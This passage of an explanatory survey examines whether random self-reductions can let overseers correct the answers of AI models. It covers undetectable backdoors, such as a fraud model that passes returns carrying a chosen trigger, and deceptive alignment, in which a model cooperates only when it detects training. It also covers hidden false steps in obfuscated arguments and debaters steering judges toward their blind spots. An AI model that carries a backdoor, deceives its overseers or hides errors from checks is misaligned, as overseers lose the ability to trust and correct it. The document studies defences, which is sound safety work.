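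Adaptive reductions, which choose later queries based on earlier answers, might get around the barriers. The counting argument fails for them because a false "no" can change which queries come next. Suppose a problem's answer is "yes" for every number from some unknown threshold upwards. With 1,024 possible thresholds, a binary search finds the right one in ten queries, which gives the answer for any x. The queries depend on the threshold but not on x, so this counts as an adaptive random self-reduction. Feigenbaum and colleagues show that, under an assumption about very long computations, NP contains a problem of this kind that has no nonadaptive random self-reduction.

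However, this example is of little use for repairing programs. The first query is always the same number, so a program that is wrong only on that number sends every search into the wrong half, even though its error rate on uniformly random inputs is less than 0.1%. A useful adaptive reduction would also have to spread its queries widely, and it is an open question whether any NP-complete problem has one.

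The other possibility is a method that isn't black-box, meaning that it uses the program's code or assumes that the program is efficient, instead of working with every oracle. Shuichi Hirahara made the first major progress of this kind on the polynomial hierarchy in 2021. He proved that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, for every distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample, then algorithms can solve every problem in the hierarchy in the worst case in time 2^(O(n/log n)). For inputs of length 1,000, and ignoring the constant, that is about 2^100 steps, which is far fewer than the 2^1000 of exhaustive search but still far from practical. The theorem also needs the whole hierarchy to be easy on average, so it doesn't give an overseer a way to repair one program.

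Hirahara's proof uses time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while most strings have none much shorter than themselves. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, prove that some question of this type is unavoidable. They compare two versions of a problem about a string of length n. In both, an algorithm must distinguish strings that some program of length s can print within t steps from strings that no program of about that length can print even with more time. The versions differ in how much more time they allow:

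| Version | Longer time limit | Example with n = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gap | a power of t, such as t² | 1 trillion steps |
| Mild gap | t plus a power of n, such as t + n² | 2 million steps |

The mild version is harder because the two kinds of string are more alike. The programs in both versions may use random bits and consult an oracle for problems in the hierarchy. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the standard version has an efficient algorithm exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the mild version has one exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Proving that the hierarchy is easy in the worst case if it is easy on average is therefore equivalent to proving that the mild version has an efficient algorithm if the standard version does.

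They also show that no relativizing proof can do this. A proof relativizes if it remains valid when every algorithm in it has access to the same oracle, as many standard arguments in complexity theory do. One oracle makes the standard version easy but leaves the mild version hard, so a successful proof must use some property of computation that fails when algorithms have access to that oracle. Settling the question for the hierarchy would be only a first step, because the corresponding statement for NP is at least as strong.

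AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but they do not appear to have settled whether NP has worst-case to average-case reductions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's results as of October 7, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns such reductions. A proof that P differs from NP would not settle that question, since NP problems could be hard in the worst case and still easy on average.

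An overseer who sends a batch of questions to a model and combines the answers is using a nonadaptive, black-box reduction, which is the kind that the barriers cover. One such procedure therefore probably cannot repair a model's answers to every question in NP. The overseer would need it most for "no" answers. If the model answers that a program can crash, it can supply an input that causes the crash, and the overseer can run the program to check. If it answers that no such input exists, there may be no short proof to check, and the overseer then needs a reduction that exploits the structure of that particular problem.

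## Do self-reductions work on trained models?

The self-correctors described so far repair programs for exactly defined functions, such as multiplication modulo 101. A trained model approximates a pattern in data, and usually nobody can write down the function it should compute. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that random self-reduction can still repair such a model after an attacker has tampered with it, if the true answers are close enough to certain simple mathematical functions. The work is theoretical, with no experiments on trained networks.

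Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The model is right about 90% of returns, but the company that trained it has inserted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave on inputs the company chooses. The company could keep a secret list of people whose returns always pass. It could also charge tax evaders for a tiny edit, such as abbreviating "Street" in an address, that gets a fraudulent return approved.

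Inspecting the model may not reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In one construction, nobody without a secret key can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Another is undetectable even to someone who can read all the model's weights, although *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this proof covers only single-layer networks with random weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors in deeper networks that remain undetectable even with unlimited computing power.

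### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a procedure that treats every model as if it might contain a backdoor. They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Zamir.

Many different models have an error rate below, say, 1% on D, and an attacker can exploit this by choosing which of them the user gets. The mitigator is the procedure that cleans the model, and it has to make the attacker's choice irrelevant. The defender first fixes a canonical distribution over clean models, such as the models that an honest training run would produce. This distribution can depend on D but not on the suspect model. The mitigator is secure if, for every suspect model with a low enough error rate, the mitigator's output is accurate on average and follows essentially the canonical distribution.

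"Essentially the same" can mean that every event has nearly the same probability under both distributions. For numerical answers, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a weaker version, in which, for every input, the mitigator's answer is almost certainly within a fixed margin of the canonical answer.

This definition guarantees that tampering has almost no effect on the answer to any question, so a model that lied on a few chosen questions would lose its influence over the answers. It doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. If the canonical model is wrong about some input, a secure mitigator will be wrong about it too.

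The guarantee has two preconditions. The suspect model must have a low error rate, which the defender can check on random labelled examples. The true answers must also be close to a known type of function, over a known distribution of inputs. The defender generally has to assume this second condition holds, so the guarantee allows for an attacker who controls the model but not the facts it is supposed to predict. The procedure should also take fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could just replace the suspect model.

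### Producing a whole clean model

A global mitigator outputs an entire clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one for functions of n bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of bits. For example, the majority vote of three bits a, b and c is

(a + b + c − abc) / 2.

A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if each of its nonzero weights has size at least τ. The weights here are ½, ½, ½ and −½, so τ is ½.

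Suppose the true answer is the majority of three particular bits out of 1,000, and the defender doesn't know which three. The mitigator queries the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all products with large weights. For yes-or-no answers, the theorem allows an error rate of up to (τ/12)², here 1/576, or about 0.17%. Errors this rare shift each weight by at most 1/6, so the four real products keep weights of at least 1/3, and all others have weights of at most 1/6. The algorithm almost certainly returns the same four products whatever the attacker did. The mitigator then ignores the suspect model and estimates the four weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples.

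Most of the computation in learning such a function from scratch goes into finding the right products. If each product contains at most log n bits, as in decision trees of that depth, the standard learning algorithm takes time on the order of n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The mitigator takes polynomial time, but the weights of these functions can be as small as 2/n, so the theorem covers only error rates up to 1/(36n²), which is one error in 36 million answers for n = 1,000.

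If a model had an error rate of 0.1%, the true function's weights would all have to be at least 0.38. The squared weights of a yes-or-no function add up to 1, so it could have at most six such weights. A much higher tolerance would require a different method, because an attacker who can change enough answers can remove one of the products, so that the algorithm doesn't find it.

### Correcting one answer at a time

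A local mitigator takes a single input x and returns a clean answer to it, which can require much less computation. Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to numerical answers that are close to a linear function of n measurements, with inputs spread uniformly over a ball or another convex region in n dimensions.

The linear corrector from modular arithmetic doesn't work here because it might query a random point r and the point x − r, but x − r can fall outside the region, and its distribution depends on x. The mitigator instead picks a uniformly random point u and draws a line from x through u to the edge of the region. It then picks a point v on this line, with probability density proportional to t^(n−1) at distance t from x. This favours distant points just enough to make v uniformly distributed over the region too. The model is therefore probably right on both u and v, and the mitigator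 extrapolates from these two answers to x.

Suppose the true answer at distance r from x along the line is 2 + 5r, so the correct answer at x is 2. If u is at distance 0.90 and v at 0.96, a correct model returns 6.5 and 6.8. The slope is 0.3/0.06 = 5, and extrapolating back to x gives 6.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 2. But if the model returns 6.81 for v, the same calculation gives 1.85, so an error of 0.01 at v becomes an error of 0.15 at x.

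Small errors like this did not arise in modular arithmetic, where each answer was either right or wrong. In n dimensions, small errors can grow by a factor proportional to n. To guarantee a final answer within δ of the linear function, the theorem requires the true answers to be within δ/(20n) of that function on at least 99% of inputs, and the model's answers to be equally close to the true ones. On the remaining inputs, the model can be wrong by any amount. The mitigator handles these larger errors by repeating the procedure and taking the median. With 6,400 pairs of points, the chance that the final answer is off by more than δ is less than one in a hundred million.

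The mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. The mitigator therefore saves work when n is very large, but with a few hundred measurements, fitting a new function would probably be easier unless labelled examples are expensive.

An attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin δ. A second version of the mitigator uses labelled examples to estimate the bias the attacker introduced, then subtracts it. This prevents any systematic bias if the noise in the true answers is symmetric and independent of the input.

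For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on the line, and the model can be arbitrarily wrong on up to 1/(20d) of inputs. The error grows much more, by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d in the theorem, which is about 41 million for degree 2 and only ten measurements.

Some of this growth is unavoidable. The zero polynomial and (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1, differ by 1 at the centre. But in 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, and the two polynomials differ by less than 0.0001 on all but about 2 parts in 10²² of it. A model that always returns zero is therefore almost perfectly accurate whichever polynomial is correct, and querying it cannot reveal the right value at the centre.

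### Why smoothing fails against backdoors

Randomized smoothing also queries a model at several points and combines the answers. It is an established defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. The method adds random noise to x several times and typically returns the model's most common answer on the resulting inputs. It works if the model is right on most inputs near x.

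An attacker who controls the model can make it wrong at every point near an input x without visibly affecting its average accuracy. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the points within distance ½ of x make up at most 2^(−100) of the volume, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If smoothing queries only these points, the attacker controls every answer, and more queries don't help. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning the training data, even when the training itself is honest.

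The local mitigator's queries all lie on a line through x, but each one on its own looks like a fresh draw from D. A query is therefore no more likely to land near x than a random input, and it lands in the corrupted neighbourhood with probability at most 8 × 10⁻³¹. To corrupt a tenth of the queries, the attacker would have to corrupt a tenth of D, which the accuracy check would reveal.

Self-reduction requires more knowledge than smoothing. It needs a formula that connects the answer at x to answers at inputs far from x, while smoothing assumes only that nearby inputs usually have the same answer.

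### When mitigation is no cheaper than learning

A mitigator can take fewer resources than learning from scratch because it chooses its own queries, while a learner has to take random examples. This advantage mostly disappears if the true answers have no structure. Suppose the answer to each input were an independent coin flip. Each query would then reveal one answer and nothing about the others, so the mitigator could only fill in a lookup table. A learner could fill in a table of the same size with about twice as many random examples, as long as the table covers only part of the inputs.

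Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Feldman to show that a black-box mitigator that has to work for every input distribution cannot in general be more efficient than learning. The learner collects a large random sample and treats it as the whole set of possible inputs. It has the right answer for every input in the sample, so it can answer the mitigator's queries itself. The argument doesn't apply if the mitigator only has to work for uniformly distributed inputs, because a sample is far from uniform over all possible inputs.

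Any practical use would therefore need a family of distributions that is common in real data and has enough structure. Goldwasser and colleagues leave finding one as an open problem. They also suggest that reading the model's weights might let a mitigator do better than their black-box methods.

### Backdoors with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles of chance and the attacker. The attacker picks the distribution D and a yes-or-no function f from some class, and chance then draws the trigger x* from D. The attacker next picks a backdoored function f* from the same class, which must disagree with f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of D. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which. The class is ε-defendable with a given confidence if the defender has a strategy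 that wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

In *Oblivious Defense*, by contrast, the distribution arises naturally and the attacker picks the input. Christiano and colleagues need a random trigger because an attacker who could choose it might make the original and backdoored functions exchangeable, so the defender couldn't tell them apart. Their defender can read the function's full description but has no trusted labels.

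For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The detector draws many samples labelled by the suspect function, uses each sample to predict the answer at the given input, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. It raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer. The samples are small enough that at least four fifths are expected to contain no tampered label.

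With enough votes, this fails with probability at most about 15 times the VC dimension times ε. For a VC dimension of 100, the bound is 0.15% if ε is one in a million, but if ε is 0.1% it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Christiano and colleagues prove that no detector can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. A class with a VC dimension of a billion is therefore defendable with high confidence only if ε is far below one in a billion.

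Every class of functions that can be learned efficiently has an efficient detector, but if certain cryptographic tools exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits does not. One of these tools is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker can use it to change a function's answer at one input and hide the change, even from a defender who has both the scrambled function and that input.

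Decision trees allow a much faster defence when inputs are uniform bit strings. A tree reads one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf after 20 or more bits. Suppose f* disagrees with f on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x*, so the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 40 bits. The leaf in f is probably less than 20 bits deep, in which case the one in f* is more than 20 bits deep. The detector only has to run f* once and count the bits it reads.

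Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when they are absent. They point out that the analogy fails because the inputs on which a deceptive model defects are not chosen at random. They also doubt that retraining on the model's own answers would help, since a similar learning process produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how the model reached an answer, as the leaf-counting method does.

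A backdoor that enters a model only through its training labels is harder to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the attacker's training procedure on those examples to reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. The defender needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an overseer worried about an unknown lie doesn't have.

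### Searching for new self-reductions

For four decades, experts had to find self-reductions by hand. Erata and colleagues built Bitween to automate the search. It runs a program for f on random values of x and r, and on combinations such as x + r, x − r and x·r. It then forms all products of the outputs up to degree 2 or 3 and uses linear regression to look for an equation relating them. The regression repeatedly drops terms with small coefficients. Bitween then rounds the remaining coefficients to simple fractions and checks the equation with computer algebra.

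This method found self-reductions for 43 of 80 functions in a benchmark the researchers assembled. A second version, which uses a language model to propose other combinations of x and r, found reductions for 64 of the 80 (80%) with Claude Opus 4.1. For example, for f(x) = e^(x²), it found that f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). Without Bitween's tools, the same language model succeeded on 64% of the functions and proposed 172 equations that failed the check or could not be verified, compared with 26 when it had the tools.

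One discovery was the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which neural networks use to turn any number into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

If σ(x + r) is 6/7 and σ(r) is 2/3, the formula gives σ(x) = 3/4. Bitween found it from 15 random samples.

An exact formula doesn't guarantee that a program can be repaired on every input. Bitween samples numbers between −10 and 10. If x is 9 and r is uniform on this range, x + r exceeds 10 in 45% of cases, so the queries follow a different distribution from the one used to measure the program's error rate. Small errors can also grow, as in the linear case. For x = 0 and r = 8, the correct result is 0.5, but if the program's value for σ(x + r) is 0.0001 too high, the formula gives about 0.59.

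The 80 functions are all standard mathematical functions of real numbers, including logarithms, trigonometric functions and neural network activation functions. Erata and colleagues also tried 17 functions of matrices, quaternions and other algebraic objects, and the version of Bitween with a language model found reductions for all of them. A reduction may exist even if Bitween finds none, because it searches only some queries and low-degree equations. Its algebraic check also needs a formula for f, which nobody has for tax fraud or for most questions people ask a language model.

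## Why can natural-language questions not be rerandomized in the same way?

Even without a formula for f, an overseer might hope to find a random self-reduction another way. Suppose the question is whether ibuprofen is safe for a 70-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin.

### Testing the conditions on one question

Erata and colleagues use a definition in which each query is uniformly distributed over all inputs. English questions have no natural uniform distribution, but the repair only requires each query to follow D, the distribution on which the overseer measured the error rate.

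Drawing a random question from D is easy if D is a log of users' questions, but combining it with the one about ibuprofen is hard. In modular arithmetic, adding a uniformly random r to x gives a uniformly random number whatever x is, and anyone who knows r can recover x. Nobody knows an operation on questions with both properties. If the random question is when workers completed the Eiffel Tower, no third question looks like an ordinary draw from D and also amounts to the "sum" of the two.

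Natural-language questions also lack a recovery function, which would compute the answer to the original question from the answers to random ones. Knowing the age of the Eiffel Tower doesn't help answer a question about ibuprofen, and neither does knowing the answers to a thousand other random questions. Subtracting 7r from 7(x + r) gives 7x because the same formula applies to every input, but no such formula links most facts about the world.

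Either condition is easy to meet alone. Questions drawn from D have the right distribution, but their answers don't determine the answer to the original question. To determine it, the overseer could draw a random yes-or-no question r, then ask the model for the answer to r and whether the ibuprofen question has the same answer. If the answer to r is yes and the ibuprofen question has a different answer, ibuprofen is not safe for this patient. Correct replies to both queries always determine the original answer, but the second query contains the original question word for word, so a model that lies about ibuprofen and warfarin can lie here too.

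The definition also requires a single true answer. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, and most doctors would advise against it, but some might accept a short course with monitoring. A UK AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, allows for such disagreement by modelling a human judge as a function that returns a probability distribution over answers. If qualified doctors disagree, two trials with different results don't show that the model made a mistake. The overseer can instead ask a more precise question, such as whether the chance of a major bleed within a month exceeds 1%, but there may be nobody who can answer it.

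Erata and colleagues also define an approximate random self-reduction, in which recovery may fail with a small probability ρ, and more often on a fraction ξ of inputs. Natural-language questions are more likely to meet this weaker definition, but the question about ibuprofen might be among the inputs in that fraction, so the overseer would again have only an average-case guarantee.

### How far queries can depart from the training distribution

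The queries may not have to follow D exactly. The density ratio B is the largest factor by which any query is more likely under the overseer's procedure than under D. The following derivation, which is not from the oversight literature, shows how B limits what the overseer can conclude.

Let e(u) be the probability that the model answers query u wrongly, so that ε is the sum of D(u)e(u) over all queries. For a fixed question x, suppose the overseer makes query u with probability Q(u), which is at most B·D(u). Then

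Pr[the answer to one query is wrong] = Σ Q(u)e(u) ≤ B Σ D(u)e(u) = Bε,

and by the union bound over k queries,

Pr[at least one of k answers is wrong] ≤ kBε.

A random self-reduction has B = 1, which gives the familiar bounds of 2ε for linear functions and (d + 1)ε for polynomials. A majority vote over repeated trials helps only if kBε is below ½, so with an error rate of 0.1% and two queries per trial, B must be below 250. If a query exceeds the factor B with total probability γ, the bound for one query becomes Bε + γ, so a few unusual queries do little harm.

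The central step comes from Leonid Levin's reductions between average-case problems. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that these reductions must not make any output more than polynomially likelier than it is under the target distribution, so a rare set of bad inputs stays rare. Levin's condition applies when the original input is also random, but an overseer needs it to hold for every fixed x.

Coding theorists have a version of this for fixed targets. A locally decodable code lets a decoder recover any one symbol of a message by reading a few positions of its encoding, even after an adversary has corrupted some of the encoding. *A Hypercontractive Inequality for Matrix-Valued Functions with Applications to Quantum Computing* (2007) considers decoders that read each of N positions with probability at most c/N. If the adversary corrupts a fraction δ of the positions, such a decoder reads a corrupted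 one with probability at most cδ, so c corresponds to kB. *Locally Decodable Quantum Codes* (2008) notes that if a decoder reads some positions much more often than others, the adversary can corrupt those.

This can happen even in arithmetic. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a program for addition and subtraction modulo n that is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the corrector picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The method needs their assumption that the errors are in random places. The first query always has x as its first number, so each possible pair (x, u) is n times as likely as it would be if both numbers were random, and B is at least n. For n = 1,000, an adversary could make the program's answer 1 too high on all 1,000 additions that start with x. These are only 0.1% of all additions, but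 the corrector's result would be 1 too high in almost every trial.

The density ratio for the ibuprofen question is much higher. If all the overseer's queries come from a set of questions with share s of D, then B is at least 1/s. Suppose questions about blood thinners and other drugs make up one in 10,000 training questions. Every paraphrase stays within this topic, so B is at least 10,000. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound on the error probability for a single query is at least 1,000%, which guarantees nothing. A tighter analysis wouldn't help, because a model that is wrong about every question on this topic and right about everything else has an error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of what the average-case guarantee allows.

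The UK AISI post describes the same problem for human judges. People may be right about most of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange questions that mostly fall within the small fraction they get wrong. A reader's comment on the post gives an extreme case, with the human replaced by an oracle that reports whether computer programs eventually stop. The programs relevant to any particular program are a tiny fraction of all programs, so the oracle could be wrong about every one of them and still stay within a small error allowance.

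B can also be hard to estimate, because the overseer knows the querying procedure but may not know how common a topic is in D. If a topic never appears in a million random training questions, its share of D is probably below three in a million. That would put B above 300,000, but the overseer can't tell from the sample how far above.

### Paraphrases and other substitutes

An overseer can still vary a question in several ways that need no algebra.

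| Method | Possible query | How to recover the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Can a woman of 70 on warfarin take ibuprofen? | Use the model's answer directly |
| Translation | The same question in Finnish | Translate the answer back |
| Changed details | Is naproxen safe for a man of 55 who takes warfarin? | Adjust for the differences |
| Decomposition | Does ibuprofen irritate the stomach lining? | Combine the answers to several subquestions |
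| Embedding | Which of these 50 prescriptions are unsafe? | Read off the entry for this patient |

Paraphrasing has the simplest recovery step and can correct errors that depend on exact wording. In the tax example, randomly rewriting each address would probably defeat a backdoor that depends on how the address is written. But paraphrasing doesn't help if the model is wrong about the whole topic, just as randomized smoothing doesn't help against backdoors.

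Translating the queries moves them further from the original wording but does not lower the density ratio B. Suppose 1% of training questions are in Finnish, and blood thinners are as common a topic in Finnish as in other languages. Then one in a million training questions is a Finnish question about blood thinners, so always asking in Finnish raises B to at least a million. Choosing languages at random, in proportion to their share of D, can bring B back to 10,000 but no lower, because one in 10,000 questions across all languages is about blood thinners. Translation also makes recovery less exact, since the nearest word for "safe" in another language may imply a different level of risk.

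Changing irrelevant details, such as the patient's name, is another kind of paraphrase. Changing the drug, the age and the other medicines spreads the queries over more of D. If questions about drug safety make up 1% of training questions, B could be as low as 100, and a single answer would be wrong with probability at most 10%. However, an answer about naproxen for a man of 55 doesn't settle whether a woman of 70 can take ibuprofen. The corrector for 7x could rely on an exact rule for how the answer changes when x changes by r, but in medicine the overseer is usually trying to learn that rule.

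Decomposition can replace a rare question with more common ones that are easier to check. But the original question largely determines the subquestions, so if the model is wrong about one of them, it may be wrong every time the overseer asks. Even a subquestion that makes up one in 10,000 training questions has a density ratio of 10,000, and with 20 subquestions the union bound is 20 times larger.

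Combining the answers can also introduce errors. An overseer who forgets to ask about kidney disease can get a right answer to every subquestion and still reach the wrong conclusion. The answers may also overlap. Three findings that each multiply the odds of harm by 10 would together multiply them by 1,000 if they are independent, but only by 10 if they all restate the result of one trial. UK AISI warns that an AI could make people overconfident by supplying evidence that looks independent but comes from a single source. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that people could combine correct results from AI agents' safety research into an overconfident assessment.

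If the model chooses how to break a question into steps, it can also hide a false step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which an opponent can only guess where the false claim is. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time.

Embedding the question in a list of 50 prescriptions keeps recovery simple. Suppose D consisted of such lists, with each entry drawn independently from the old distribution. About 0.5% of lists would mention a blood thinner, so B could fall fiftyfold, from 10,000 to about 200. But a list counts as wrong if any entry is wrong. A model that is wrong on 0.1% of entries can therefore be wrong on up to 5% of lists, and 200 times 5% is 10, the same as 10,000 times 0.1%.

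### A detour through PSPACE

Complexity theory suggests an indirect way to rerandomize some of these questions. Some PSPACE-complete problems have random self-reductions, and Irving and colleagues show that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE when an efficient algorithm H replaces the human judge. Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, until H accepts. This condition is a quantified formula, and with enough turns such formulas can express any problem in PSPACE. An overseer could therefore take a question that debate can settle, write it as such a formula, translate the formula into a PSPACE-complete problem with a random self-reduction, and query the model on random instances of that problem.

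This route could combine rerandomization with decomposition. *Quantum learning algorithms imply circuit lower bounds* (2020) describes a problem in PSPACE that Trevisan and Vadhan constructed. The answers to shorter inputs of this problem determine the answer to every longer one. The problem also has a random self-reduction, so an overseer could correct the answers at each length before using them at the next, which would stop errors from building up.

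However, the random instances would look nothing like the questions in D. A typical one might be to evaluate a polynomial with thousands of variables at a random point, modulo a large prime. Such questions almost never appear in D, so B is enormous, and a model's honesty about everyday questions guarantees nothing about its answers to these.

If the overseer trained the model on the random instances instead, the model would have to solve a PSPACE-complete problem on most inputs, which is about as hard as solving it on every input. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

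### Why a human judge is an obstacle

The route also requires the judge to be a known algorithm. Arithmetization turns logical operations such as "or" into polynomials, working from the algorithm's description. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so the overseer has to treat the judge as an oracle.

A suitable polynomial still exists. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2026) states the standard fact that every function on a grid of points has a unique low-degree extension, a polynomial that agrees with the function on the grid and has limited degree in each variable. Suppose a judge's verdict depends on two bits, and let H(0,1) be the verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no, when the first bit is 0 and the second is 1. The value of the extension at the point (2,3) is

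2H(0,0) − 3H(0,1) − 4H(1,0) + 6H(1,1),

so calculating it can require all four verdicts. A question of 125 characters takes about 1,000 bits to store, and one value of its extension can depend on 2^1000 verdicts. Nor can the overseer ask the judge for the value directly, because no English question has a bit equal to 2.

In *Algebrization* (2008), Aaronson and Wigderson study proofs that remain valid if an algorithm can query an extension of an oracle as well as the oracle itself. They mention an observation by Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka that shows how much access to the extension can help. If the extension has degree at most 1 in each variable, its value at the point where every variable is ½ is the average of all the oracle's answers, so one query is enough to count the "yes" answers among all 2^n.

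An overseer who wanted to train a model on these extended questions would have to score its answers. If the judge is a known algorithm, the overseer could do this using the theorem IP = PSPACE, which shows that an efficient verifier can check any computation in PSPACE by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier finishes by evaluating a polynomial at a random point, which is impossible if the polynomial depends on a person's verdicts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem is false when computations can consult a black box, as they do when they depend on human judgement.

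Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) prove in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every oracle whose answers are independent coin flips. They consider whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of n-bit strings. A PSPACE algorithm can query every string and track whether the count is odd. But when n = 100, a verifier that makes a million queries must skip almost all of the 2^100 strings, and there is at least one string that it queries with probability at most 8 × 10⁻²⁵. Changing the oracle's answer to that string turns an odd count into an even one but barely affects the verifier's chance of accepting, so the verifier can't reliably accept true claims and reject false ones. With access to the extension, it could get the count from a single query.

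The theorem rules out a proof that works for every judge. But human judgement isn't purely random, so it may have structure that a different method could use.

With two competing provers, the polynomial is unnecessary. In the parity example, Alice states how many "yes" answers there are among the strings starting with 0 and among those starting with 1. Bob points out which number is false, and they keep halving the disputed set until, after 100 rounds, only one string is left for the judge to check. A debate could check a value of the extension similarly, but Alice would first have to add up as many as 2^1000 verdicts. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid such impossible workloads for the honest debater and need only a constant number of human judgements, but they are limited to polynomial-time computations, which rules out sums of this size.

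The overseer could also replace the judge with a model that predicts the judge's verdicts, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to save human time. The predictor is a known algorithm, so arithmetization applies to it. But the method would reproduce the predictor's mistakes, and its queries would still be far from anything in D.

### Questions that keep enough structure

Some questions in ordinary language have random self-reductions because their content is mathematical. If a user asks a model in words to multiply a number by 7, the linear corrector works as before. However, B equals 1 only relative to a distribution of random multiplication problems. If such problems make up one in 10,000 training questions, B relative to D is at least 10,000, the same as for the question about ibuprofen. So the overseer has to measure the error rate separately on random multiplication problems,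 which is easy because a computer can generate and check them.

The reduction for shuffles in *Ceiling of a Task* would also work for a word puzzle about rearranging books on a shelf. The puzzles it generates contain completely random rearrangements, so a low error rate on puzzles that only swap two books at a time would not be enough.

Formal mathematics has exact statements and definite answers, but these alone don't give it a random self-reduction. Questions about polynomials, matrices or discrete logarithms may have one, but there is no known way to add a random theorem to a conjecture and recover whether the conjecture is true. If the model can supply a formal proof, a computer can check it and the overseer doesn't need a reduction.

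Code varies in the same way. An overseer can correct the outputs of a routine for multiplying matrices or computing a Fourier transform. But the answers for other, randomly chosen programs usually reveal little about whether a particular large program has a security flaw.

Numerical estimates can have useful structure even in medicine. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, so a doctor might want to estimate a patient's kidney function. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which is commonly used for this, is linear in age if weight and blood creatinine stay the same. For a woman who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1 mg/dL, it gives 76.5 millilitres per minute at age 50 and 68 at age 60. Extrapolating to age 70 gives 59.5, which matches the formula. An overseer who knew only that the relationship was linear could correct a model's estimate for this patient using its estimates for other ages, if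 those were accurate enough. Deciding whether ibuprofen is safe for her at that level of kidney function would still require judgement, because there is no such formula for that decision.

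## Does asking in many wordings and taking the majority remove errors?

An overseer without a random self-reduction can still ask in eleven wordings whether ibuprofen is safe for the patient on warfarin, and take the majority answer. All eleven wordings are close to the original question, so the bounds in the last section give no guarantee. The vote may still help if the model's errors change with the wording.

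Suppose two models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. The first has a 10% chance of answering any wording of any question wrongly, independently of the other wordings. A majority vote over 11 wordings is wrong only if at least six of the answers are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. This guarantee holds for each question separately. The second model answers the same 10% of questions wrongly in every wording and the rest correctly in every wording. A majority vote is therefore still wrong on 10% of questions, however many wordings are used.

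Asking each question once can't distinguish the two models, but asking it in two wordings can, because the first model gets both wordings wrong on 1% of questions and the second does on 10%.

### What a correlated vote is worth

Most real models fall between these extremes. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. With an error rate of ε, a single score has variance σ² = ε(1 − ε). Suppose that any two scores have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the average of N scores then adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N²:

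variance of the average = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

Independent votes would give σ²/N. The N correlated votes are therefore worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

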